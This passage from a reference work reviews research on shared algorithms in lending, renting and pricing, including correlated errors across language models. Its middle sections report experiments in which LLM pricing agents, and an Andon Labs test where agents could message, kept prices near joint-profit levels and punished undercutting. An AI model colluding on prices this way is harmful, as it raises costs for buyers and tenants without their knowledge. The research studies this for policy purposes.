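Whether training more models helps a person whom one model misjudges depends on the source of the error. Training usually involves some randomness, and if that caused the error, the person may do better with another model trained on the same data. For learning methods with a certain kind of stability, the chance that all the models misjudge this person shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows. If the error comes from the data, retraining on the same data doesn't help.

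Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small group of qualified people who are missing from the shared data. If the group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Every model may then refuse them all, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from people who don't repay. The chance of missing the group falls to 5% with 3,000 records and to below 1% with 5,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case every training method needs the extra data.

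However, credit files are not a random sample. If people are missing because they have never borrowed, collecting more files of the same kind won't add them.

### When a more accurate tool makes decisions worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that firms' decisions can get worse overall when they share a screening tool, even if the tool is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. The harm to individuals may therefore come without any overall improvement in decisions.

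In the model, two firms choose in random order from the same applicants, and each takes the highest-ranked one still available. A firm can use its own ranking or a more accurate shared one. In an invented example, two landlords have one apartment each and choose from three applicants, two who would pay the rent and one who wouldn't. A landlord's own assessment ranks the non-paying applicant first 10% of the time, second 40% and last 50%. The shared tool never ranks that applicant first, and ranks them second 39% of the time and last 61%.

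If both landlords use the shared tool, the two top-ranked applicants get the apartments, so the bad applicant gets one 39% of the time. If both rely on their own assessments, the first landlord picks the bad applicant 10% of the time. Otherwise one good and one bad applicant remain, and the second landlord assesses them afresh and prefers the bad one 30% of the time. The bad applicant therefore gets an apartment 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 37% of the time, less often than with the shared tool, even though each landlord's own assessment is less accurate than the tool.

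Neither landlord has a reason to go back to using its own assessment. If the rival uses the shared tool, a landlord gets the bad tenant 19.5% of the time with the tool and 20% of the time without it. If the rival uses its own assessment, the difference is much larger, 8.8% with the tool and 18.5% without it. So both landlords adopt the tool, and each one's risk of getting the bad tenant rises from 18.5% to 19.5%.

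Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two conditions, some shared tool will have this effect even though it is more accurate than firms' own assessments, however accurate those are. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the first name on either list must be better on average than the second name on that list, so the firm that chooses second benefits from using an independent ranking. Second, a firm must do better when the rival that chose before it used a less accurate ranking, because better applicants are then still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road makes every driver's journey longer.

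The loss in the example is small, and such losses are limited unless the tools are heavily biased. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the model to any number of firms and tools. It proves that when each firm picks the tool that suits it, the total value of the chosen applicants is at least half the best achievable total. This requires, roughly, that every tool be more likely to rank any two applicants in the right order than in the wrong one. The guarantee weakens as tools become systematically biased, and with enough bias there is no limit on the loss.

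This still allows half the value to be lost, although they call it reassuring. Their proof also assumes that no applicant has a negative value to a firm, but a borrower who defaults costs the lender money. The total counts only what firms gain from the people they choose, so it leaves out the harm to applicants who are refused.

Both models cover a single round of decisions. Over many rounds, a shared tool may also prevent firms from learning. If every lender refuses the same people, nobody finds out which of them would have repaid. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend shared tools against most objections but consider this one perhaps the most compelling. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 result.) In their simulations of repeated hiring, firms that started with independent information chose better people over time than firms that all started with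 the same information. But firms that pooled everyone's information from the start did better still, so the problem may be less that firms share a model than that the model contains only one firm's worth of information.

### Does a shared tool exclude more people?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman object to shared tools on the applicants' behalf in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), an article about what this reference calls systemic rejection. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), which Creel co-wrote, summarizes their claim that excluding the same people at scale is unfair to them even if the model is accurate overall. It is wrong even if the excluded people do not share a race or sex. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel and Hellman even propose banning any one company's algorithm from dominating a whole sector of hiring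 or lending.

Creel has since based the objection on a principle from moral philosophy, that a system is unjust if someone could reasonably reject it. Creel argues that a person turned away by every firm could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion instead of just moving it to other people. The alternative Creel favours is some randomness in decisions.

Jain and colleagues reach a similar view using the legal theorist Joseph Fishkin's idea of a *bottleneck*, a narrow place that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. They give approval by tenant-screening algorithms as an example. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and if those who fail to pass are almost entirely shut out. It is legitimate if there is a good reason for it. On this view, even a well-justified test can violate equal opportunity when too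 much depends on it.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared tool needn't exclude more people. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and firms fill them all, ten people go without a job, whatever software the firms use. An applicant refused by one firm may still get a job at the next, because the first firm's top choices are no longer available and the next firm moves down the list.

In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) model a market with many firms. Each applicant has a true value, which firms can only estimate. The firms either all use the same estimate or each use a separate one. Each firm makes offers to every applicant whose estimate is above its cutoff, and the cutoffs adjust until each firm fills exactly its number of places. The same number of applicants get a place in both cases, because firms set a higher cutoff when they use separate estimates.

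Suppose five landlords with ten apartments each screen the same 100 applicants, who are all equally good, so differences in their scores are pure chance. If the landlords share a score, each approves the top 50%, and 50 people find a home. With five independent scores, approving 50% would let nearly everyone pass somewhere. Each landlord must therefore set a higher bar and approve only about 13% to end up with 50 tenants, since 1 − 0.87⁵ is roughly 50%.

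The two systems differ in who gets the places. As the number of firms grows, independent assessments come close to selecting only the best applicants. An applicant gets in if the highest of their many scores passes the cutoff, and the highest of many scores turns out to be a reliable guide to true value, even when each single score is not. With a shared score, a good applicant who happens to score badly misses out however many firms there are. (The result requires that very large errors be rare. If they are common enough, Hedden and Raghavan note, the highest score says nothing about true value and independent assessment becomes a lottery.)

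Independent scores have drawbacks for applicants too. Peng and Garg find that with a shared score, everyone who gets a place gets their first choice, because an applicant who passes one firm's cutoff passes them all. Independent scores also favor people who send more applications. In the apartment example, a renter who can afford only one application fee has a 13% chance of getting a home if the landlords' scores are independent and a 50% chance if they share one.

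Hedden and Raghavan also question whether people are owed a chance at every firm. They suggest that when some applicants have better claims than others, fairness may only require giving places to those with the strongest claims. But this argument doesn't justify a shared tool that misjudges whose claims are strongest, and in Peng and Garg's model such a tool leaves out more of the best applicants. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a vendor could merge many firms' assessments into one model. In their simulations of a market with 1,000 candidates, a merged model picked slightly better people than independent firms did, though they doubt that vendors could build one cheaply. They also expect competition to help, because a firm can profit from finding good applicants whom the shared tool overlooks. That incentive is weak in mortgage lending, where the companies that buy the loans set the terms.

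### When scores agree more for one group than another

A fixed total also does not determine how the places are divided between groups. Hedden and Raghavan argue that neither system is clearly more likely to shut out an entire race or sex, because that depends on how biased one assumes the algorithms to be. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (2022, revised December 2025), find that inequality can arise without bias in any single ranking when firms' scores agree more closely for one group than for another, for instance because the data are less informative about one of the groups.

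In the example of five landlords with 50 apartments, suppose half of the 100 applicants get independent scores and the other half get the same score from every landlord. If the two halves are equally good and each landlord approves the same share of both, that share has to be about 24.5% to fill the apartments. Roughly 38 people in the first half then find a home, but only 12 in the second. If scores were independent for everyone or shared for everyone, 25 in each half would find one.

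Castera and colleagues prove that as scores become more correlated for one group, more of its members miss out. Their proof covers markets with two institutions, and larger markets where the institutions are alike. Fewer people in that group pass anywhere, so cutoffs fall and members of other groups take the places. This is the same gap that Gradwohl and colleagues describe, but in a market where the total can't change. The fixed number of places prevents a shared tool from excluding more people overall, but the tool can still change which groups they come from.

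### Fixed places and cutoffs

Hedden and Raghavan concede that if firms accept everyone above a fixed cutoff, more people are accepted when the firms use independent tools. They object that this comparison implicitly assumes there are more jobs when the tools are independent. They extend the objection to lending, since creditors have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend.

For most US mortgages that is a poor approximation. A lender that sells a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac gets its money back and can lend it again, and the two companies buy loans that meet their rules, not a fixed number of the best ones. When the underwriting system wrongly turns down a borrower, that doesn't free up a loan for someone else. In the two-lender example, moving from independent models to a shared one denies loans to another 16 of every 100 good borrowers, and nobody else gets those loans. Hedden and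 Raghavan's reply fits better where a lender keeps its loans and has limited funds, as a small bank might.

Apartments are closer to their case, at least in the short run. A city can't add many homes within a year, and if landlords fill every apartment, when one applicant is refused, another gets the lease. A shared tool then changes who goes without a home but not how many people do. But landlords don't always fill every apartment. Many apply cutoffs, such as a minimum credit score, and may keep a unit empty until someone passes. Where buildings have vacancies, a wrongly refused applicant could often have moved in without displacing anyone.

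Even in a full market, it matters whether the same people lose each time. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared tool would make this worse, because any decent algorithm changes its rankings as people gain credentials or improve their records, and independent tools can also leave the same person out year after year. Their argument is reasonable for things an applicant can change. But if an applicant's file wrongly lists someone else's eviction, the applicant can't correct that through better conduct, and the error can count against them in one search after another.

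### What independent decisions cost lenders

Independent tests also give bad borrowers more chances. Suppose each of five lenders approves 20% of the people who won't repay. If the lenders share a tool, they all approve the same 20%. If their errors are independent, a bad borrower who applies to all five has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of being refused by all of them, so 67% of bad borrowers get a loan.

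*Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models a market where banks use imperfect and independent tests. As the number of banks rises, a larger share of applicants pass at least one test, and the average borrower becomes less creditworthy.

Economists call the resulting problem for a bank a *winner's curse*, meaning that the borrowers it wins tend to be those other banks turned down. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants are good and 20 are bad, and every lender wrongly refuses 20% of the good ones and wrongly approves 20% of the bad ones. The first lender refuses 16 good applicants and 16 bad ones. So half of the applicants who go on to a second lender are bad, compared with a fifth at the first. A lender that can't tell whether an applicant has already been refused elsewhere has to allow for that possibility.

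If lenders keep the same cutoff, replacing the shared tool with five independent ones adds 16 good loans and about 9 bad ones. Lenders profit from the change only if a bad loan loses less than about 1.7 times what a good loan earns. A default can cost much of the amount lent, while a good loan earns only interest, so lenders would probably raise their cutoffs. The last row of the table assumes they raise them until bad borrowers are no more likely to get a loan than under the shared tool. It also assumes that good and bad borrowers' scores each follow a bell curve with the same spread.

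| | Good borrowers each lender refuses | Good borrowers all five refuse | Bad borrowers who get a loan | Share of loans that go to bad borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tool | 20% | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| Independent tools, same cutoff | 20% | 0.03% | 67% | 14% |
| Independent tools, stricter cutoff | 51% | 3.5% | 20% | 5% |

Good borrowers who can apply to all five lenders therefore lose only a small part of their gain from independence when lenders tighten their standards. But a good borrower who applies to just one lender then has a 51% chance of refusal, compared with 20% under the shared tool.

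There is some evidence that real lenders face this problem. *The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer, 1997) presents what it describes as the first empirical evidence of it, and considers how shared filters such as commercial credit scores reduce it. That is the lenders' best argument for a shared tool, because a bad borrower can't keep applying until someone makes a mistake if everyone uses the same score. Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene describe how the problem can deepen a downturn. As banks refuse more people, each bank expects more of its applicants to have been refused elsewhere, so it tightens its standards further.

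Lenders can also respond by charging more. Beyhaghi, Fracassi and Weitzner (2026) explain that when a market has more banks, each bank worries more that other banks have already rejected its applicants, which can raise average interest rates and let lower-quality borrowers get loans. Texas McCombs' *More Banks Mean Higher Costs for Borrowers*, a university summary of Fracassi's research, reports that interest rates are 0.07 percentage points higher for every six additional banks in a county. That is a modest $7 a year on each $10,000 borrowed.

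The benefits of independence shown in the table also depend on the lenders' errors being unrelated. If lenders set stricter cutoffs because they fear lending to applicants whom others have rejected, but still use the same credit files, a good borrower whose file contains an error has to meet those cutoffs without gaining a real second chance at another lender.

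## Experiments: do pricing algorithms and AI agents learn to keep prices high?

In the theory of shared pricing tools, a vendor decides what the software recommends. But firms might also reach the prices that maximize their combined profit without anyone choosing those prices. Each firm would set its own program to maximize that firm's profit, and the programs would arrive at those prices by reacting to each other.

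Researchers have used simulated markets to test whether pricing algorithms and AI agents learn to keep prices high. They often use the same market, in which two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to supply. If each firm sets its price to maximize its own profit, both charge about $1.47 and each sells to 47% of potential buyers. The price that maximizes their combined profit is about $1.92. At that price, each firm sells to only 36% of potential buyers but earns about 50% more.

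### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of Q-learning programs compete in this market. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face (here, the prices both firms charged recently) and a column for each price it could charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period the program updates one cell:

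new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. If the old estimate was 5.00, the firm just earned 0.30, and the highest estimate in the new situation is 5.20, the old estimate rises to 5.04. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random in case another price earns more.

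The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they typically settled on prices well above the level expected if each maximized only its own profit, and somewhat below the level that would maximize their combined profit. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the old price. With three or four firms, the effect was weaker but still substantial.

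The punishments matter because high prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation in which firms chose quantities. Programs with no memory of past actions can't punish anyone, yet they restricted output even more than programs with memory.

The programs learned slowly, over hundreds of thousands of repetitions. A landlord who changed rents once a day would need about 274 years to complete 100,000. Prices began to rise much earlier, though. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, but the result would depend on how closely the simulated rivals resembled the real ones.

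For reasons like these, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, doubt that the finding has much practical relevance. The journal version adds that the competitors must all use the same algorithm, start it at the same moment, and give it the same settings and the same list of possible prices. They must also keep using it, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried performed better. Den Boer and colleagues argue that so much synchronization suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement.

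This objection is strong when firms develop their software separately, but weaker when they buy from one vendor, which could supply them all with the same algorithm and settings without the firms agreeing on anything.

Whether prices stay high also depends on the algorithm. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where two firms sell an identical product and the cheaper one gets all the customers. After 10 million periods, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings had ended near the own-profit price, which is close to cost in this market. One algorithm kept prices near the maximum when it played against a copy of itself.

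### Language models as pricing managers

A language model can set prices without this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of the two firms an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, the agent received its firm's costs, sales and profits, both firms' prices over the last 100 periods, and its own earlier notes. It then wrote new notes and chose a price. Fish and colleagues told it in plain language to maximize long-run profit, but not how demand worked or that its competitor was also a computer program.

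The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. Prices exceeded the own-profit level under both versions, but the first led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to the joint-profit maximum. Under the second, the average price was $1.69, about halfway between the own-profit and joint-profit levels. It stayed at $1.69 when the second version also said that profit received sooner is better than profit received later, which should have made undercutting more attractive.

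The agents' notes suggest that they set prices to avoid price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with either a warning about price wars or advice to undercut rivals, and had it set its price again. The warning raised prices slightly, by about 4 cents, and the advice lowered them by about as much.

The agents also punished price cuts only mildly. When a competitor charged 10 cents less in one period, agents given the instructions that produced the highest prices charged about 1 cent less in the next, and some of that cut persisted. Agents given the other instructions charged only about 0.2 cents less. These responses are consistent with collusion in the economists' sense, but the agents may also have kept prices high simply because they seldom tried to undercut.

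In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a model two years newer, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices. Prices were still high. They averaged $1.79, about 70% of the way from the level where each seller maximizes its own profit to the level that maximizes the sellers' joint profit. Profits rose by less, about 43% of the way between the profits at those two price levels.

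None of these agents could send messages. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

### Which differences break coordination

Coordination is easier between identical agents because each faces a rival that reasons as it does. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) made two AI sellers differ in one respect at a time. They mostly used a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs for each comparison. Two identical agents that valued future profit charged $1.80 on average, 22% above the own-profit price.

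The price fell to 10% above that level when one agent maximized only the current period's profit, because it gained nothing by giving up a sale today for higher prices later. The price fell to 7% above it when one agent could not see its rival's past prices. That agent set a cautious price and kept it, while its rival charged slightly less to win customers.

Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program worked even better. The language model held its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning program kept changing its own, and the two never settled. Pairing a larger version of DeepSeek-R1 with a smaller one made almost no difference. The two models took more than twice as long to settle, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following, but still ended 21% above the own-profit price.

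More sellers also weakened coordination. Keppo and colleagues report prices 11% above the competitive level with four sellers and 3% above it with five. These figures understate the gap because they compare every market with the own-profit price for two sellers, and own-profit prices fall as sellers are added. With four sellers the own-profit price is $1.33, so the agents' average price of $1.63 was about 23% above it. Still, four agents covered about 42% of the distance from the own-profit to the joint-profit price, compared with about 73% for two agents.

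Tests with a more capable model give less support to the title's claim of fragility. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. Two identical agents charged 57% more than the own-profit price. Mismatched pairs charged 36% more when only one agent valued future profit and 42% more when only one could see its rival's prices. The joint-profit price is 31% above the own-profit price, so even the mismatched pairs charged more than a single owner would have.

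A direct instruction to avoid collusion worked much better. Prices fell close to cost in most cases, well below the own-profit level. But according to a summary in Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), instructions forbidding collusion did not reduce it in the *Institutional AI* (2026) experiments, where language models chose quantities instead of prices, while an outside enforcement system did. Keppo and colleagues also acknowledge that firms may have little reason to write such an instruction and that regulators may be unable to check whether they did.

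### A common vendor or a common base model

The table is about whether the differences that Keppo and colleagues tested with DeepSeek-R1 would remain if sellers bought from the same vendor, or from different vendors that built on the same base model.

| Difference between two sellers | Price above the own-profit level | Would a common vendor remove it? | Would a common base model remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
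| None | 22% | – | – |
| Only one values future profit | 10% | Yes, if the vendor sets the goal | No |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 7% | Yes, if the vendor gives both the same data | No |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2–8% | Yes | Yes |
| Larger and smaller versions of a model | 21% | Yes | Yes, but it hardly matters |

A shared vendor could remove every difference in the table and could also write the agents' instructions, which had a large effect in the experiments by Fish and colleagues. If firms shared only a base model, each vendor or customer would still decide what the agent should aim for and what it can see.

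Those choices can affect prices more than the model does. Bichler and colleagues gave some language-model agents the full history of both firms' prices and had them choose a price every period. These agents kept prices high even in the market for identical products. Other agents got only summaries of how profitable their own past prices had been, and every 25 periods they chose a set of prices and a probability for each. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the own-profit level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examined only the model and its instructions would miss an important cause of high prices.

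Lee's experiment tests more directly whether it matters that competitors use the same model. It has four sellers instead of two, which raises the price that maximizes their joint profit to $2.05. Undercutting that price is very profitable, since a seller that drops to $1.50 while the other three stay at $2.05 raises its own profit by about 70%. Lee used the cheapest models from four companies, with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, and ran each combination 20 times, with 200 periods per run.

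When all four sellers used the same model, the results depended heavily on the model. Sellers using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 79% of the extra profit available from joint-profit pricing, compared with 72% for those using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for those using a DeepSeek model. Sellers using OpenAI's GPT-5-nano earned less than they would have under own-profit pricing, because their prices drifted up to an average of $2.62 and drove buyers away. Sharing a base model therefore doesn't guarantee successful coordination, though buyers in the GPT-5-nano case still paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

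Mixing models didn't reliably help buyers either. On average, sellers gained 31% of the extra profit in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers together gained 92%, more than sellers in all-Gemini or all-Claude markets. When each seller used a different model, they gained 2%. Lee treats the 2% result as evidence that full diversity reduces coordination, but no effect of mixing is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* also found that pairs of models from different companies coordinated about as much as identical pairs.

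Sellers that use the same base model can still make very similar decisions. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at $3.00, and every Claude seller opened at $2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price then stayed at $3.00, which was so high that each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned if each had set its price to maximize its own profit. If several landlords gave the same model similar instructions, they might also start from the same rent without discussing it.

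Lee's results also suggest that much of this coordination depends on inertia. When a rival newly undercut them after the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers lowered their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. A rival that noticed this could undercut them and take customers at little risk. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers earned the most, and Gemini sellers, which tended to keep the highest price, earned less than Claude sellers.

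The evidence that a common vendor could make coordination easier is fairly good, although these experiments used separate agents and didn't test an actual vendor. The evidence that a common base model could do the same is weaker. A shared model may give competitors the same starting point, but the results depend on the model and how each firm uses it.

### When people can hand over pricing

In most of these simulations the software sets every price, but in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) people chose whether to use it. The 300 participants played five pricing games in pairs, changing partners between games. In each round both players picked a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and the player with the lower price sold to all 60 simulated buyers, who would pay up to 4. If the prices were equal, the players split the buyers.

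A third of the participants had no software. Another third could let a program set all their prices for a game. The program had already learned to collude through Q-learning. The rest could get recommendations from the program and override them. The program started at a price of 4, which maximized the players' joint profit. If the rival undercut it, it charged 1, and it returned to 4 only after both players had charged 1 in the same round. Participants knew how well the program had performed and practised against it beforehand.

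When both players handed over their pricing, the price was always 4. In the first game, average prices were also higher among participants who could delegate, about 3.2 compared with 2.5 without software. By the last game the order had reversed:

| Treatment | Average price in the last game |
|---|---|
| No software | 3.1 |
| Option to hand over pricing | 2.7 |
| Option to receive recommendations | 2.2 |

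Part of the explanation is that people without software learned to cooperate, so their prices rose from game to game. After the first game, both players delegated in only about a quarter of the pairs that could, and just one player did in around half.

In about a third of those mixed pairs, the other player exploited the program's predictable behaviour. The player charged 3 while the program charged 4, taking every buyer, and when the program dropped to 1, charged 1 too so that it would return to 4. Each cycle earned the undercutter 180 points and then 30, an average of 105 a round, while the player who had delegated got 0 and then 30. Both would have earned 120 every round at a price of 4, so undercutting reduced the undercutter's own earnings as well. Normann and colleagues attribute the undercutting to a desire to do better than the opponent.

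This behaviour discouraged people from delegating, and fewer did so in later games, even though delegating still earned more on average. Against a rival who delegated, a player earned 120 points a round by delegating and 95 by setting prices personally. Against a rival who didn't delegate, the figures were 57 and 50. But players whom a rival repeatedly undercut in this way earned only about 21.

On average, 82% of participants who were offered recommendations used the program, compared with 53% of those who had to hand over control. But those who received recommendations often ignored them. When the program recommended a price of 1, people charged more than that 32% to 43% of the time. The program waited for both players to charge 1 before recommending 4 again, so a punishment meant to last one round could last much longer, in one case 21 rounds. People also often charged less than 4 when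 the program recommended 4, which set off new punishments.

Other lab results suggest the opposite. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, had participants design pricing rules in a dashboard like those that online sellers use. Participants chose a starting price and how to respond when a rival was cheaper, and the rules then competed for 50 periods. Most of the features the researchers added to the dashboard, including warnings about price wars, raised prices. Average prices were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made rule that matched the rival's behaviour. Adding advice from a language model did not raise them further.

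These participants couldn't change their rules during a game, so nobody could override the software in the middle of a punishment. That may be why the two studies disagree. Coordination seems more likely to last when a vendor supplies a cooperative default and users don't change it. Hillenbrand and colleagues also had language models design the rules. Models that reason before answering reached substantially higher prices than people did, while models without that ability reached low prices. Lee's experiment kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so it may understate how well newer models coordinate.

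### From simulated markets to apartments

These experiments show that firms' software can keep prices above the own-profit level without the firms agreeing to coordinate or even wanting to. They are much weaker evidence of how far rents might rise.

None of these experiments is set in housing, lending or insurance. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) comes closer to rental software, since it uses RealPage as an example and lets participants decide whether to follow the advice. But the participants choose quantities rather than rents.

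The simulated sellers can also serve everyone who wants to buy, whereas landlords have a limited number of apartments. Coordination may raise rents only slightly when buildings are nearly full, so the 31% gap between the two prices in the standard simulation can't be used to estimate the gap in a real city.

Feedback in the experiments is also unusually fast and clear. In most of them, sellers see their rivals' exact prices and their own sales after every period, and market conditions never change. In rental housing, a building may sign only a few leases in a week, most tenants stay for months or years, and demand varies with the season. A landlord who leases fewer apartments than expected can't easily tell whether a competitor has cut its rent or fewer people are moving. This uncertainty should make it harder for separate agents to coordinate.

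Pooling data on the rents in signed leases would make the rental market more like the experiments, because landlords could see when a rival had undercut them. Keppo and colleagues say their result on unequal access to data supports the limits on data sharing in the proposed RealPage settlement. But in their experiment only one of the two sellers lost access to its rival's prices. The settlement limits the data RealPage can use for all its customers, who can still see each other's advertised rents. The experiment doesn't show what happens when both sellers have equally poor data.

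RealPage's customers also rejected many recommendations, so the behaviour Normann and colleagues observed could have lowered rents. But participants in their experiment could override the software without extra effort, while RealPage's customers had to do more work to reject a recommendation than to accept it. A property manager who answers to an owner also has less reason than a player in a game to give up profit just to beat a rival.

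The biggest difference is that separate agents in the simulations have to find a high price and keep to it without communicating. The vendor of a shared pricing tool can recommend the rent that maximizes joint profit to all its customers. An experiment in which separate agents fail to coordinate is therefore weak evidence that a shared tool wouldn't keep rents high. The experiments are more relevant to landlords who each buy their own AI agent and let it respond to competitors' advertised rents.

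## Experiments: do different AI models refuse the same people?

A second lender helps a wrongly refused borrower only if its model makes different mistakes from the first lender's. Researchers have tested whether models from different vendors make different mistakes. They have mostly used exam questions and job applications, because it is easy to give dozens of models the same material. Only a few experiments involve loans.

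### Counting shared failures

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, ran the first tests of whether models with shared components fail the same people. Their measure compares how often every model fails the same person with how often that would happen if the models' errors were unrelated:

share of people whom all the models fail ÷ (failure rate of model 1 × failure rate of model 2 × …)

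A result of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. Suppose three lenders consider the same 100 good borrowers and each wrongly refuses 20 of them. If their errors were unrelated, all three would refuse 0.2³ = 0.8% of the borrowers. If all three refuse the same 4%, the result is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5.

The ratio measures how much the models' refusals overlap, not how much harm they do. Two models that refuse exactly the same 5% of good borrowers have a ratio of 20, because by chance both would refuse only 0.25%. Two models that refuse the same 20% have a ratio of 5 but shut out four times as many people. Ratios are therefore comparable only between groups with the same number of models and similar error rates.

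Bommasani, Creel and colleagues trained models on standard datasets, including German credit records. Models trained on the same data reliably shared more failures than models trained on separate data. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. So two lenders that train their own models on the same credit files will probably share some mistakes, but two that build on the same language model may or may not.

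### Does a different vendor help?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared every pair of language models on each of two public leaderboards, which give many models the same multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Stanford's leaderboard (71 models, 14,042 questions) and 42% of the time on Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions). If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

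More accurate models agreed with each other more often. On Stanford's leaderboard, agreement was about 14 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points higher when they came from the same company. On Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, agreement was 7 points higher for models from the same company, 8 points higher for models with the same architecture, and about 5 points higher for more accurate models.

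These percentages don't carry over directly to lending, because an exam question has several wrong answers, while a model can be wrong about a good borrower only by refusing them. Two models that misjudge the same good borrower always make the same mistake, so the relevant measure is how often both misjudge the same person.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) is closer to that situation, because the models it tests choose the better of two texts and can be wrong in only one way. On one test, errors by the most capable models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. If two lenders' errors were correlated this strongly and each wrongly refused 20% of good borrowers, about 11% of good borrowers would be refused by both, rather than the 4% expected if the errors were unrelated.

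Pairing a top model with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, reduced the correlation to 0.07. But the open-weight models were less accurate on that test, so a lender that used one to avoid making the same mistakes as other lenders would have to accept more mistakes overall.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) also found that it made little difference whether two models came from the same company. Among 15 models on a hard general-knowledge test, the average error correlation was 0.40 within a company and 0.38 between companies.

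Some pairs of models are more independent than others, though. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to open-ended questions from 38 models and used a compression program to measure how much structure each pair's answers shared. They then measured how often the same pairs gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086, so even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance. A lender looking for a second opinion from another model would still learn more from a test like this than from the vendor's name.

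The highest correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Some overlap is unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Similarly, lenders tend to make the same mistake about a borrower who looks risky on paper and then repays.

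### Shared mistakes or hard cases?

Models might fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement mostly shrank sharply, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than expected.

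A lending example shows why. Suppose two models never misjudge the half of good borrowers who have long credit histories, but each wrongly refuses 40% of the half with short histories. Each model then refuses 20% of good borrowers overall. If the models' errors are otherwise unrelated, both refuse 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the borrowers with short histories, or 8% of all good borrowers. Chance would give 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the 2022 measure is 8% ÷ 4% = 2. A baseline that allows for short histories is 8%, which brings the measure down to 1.

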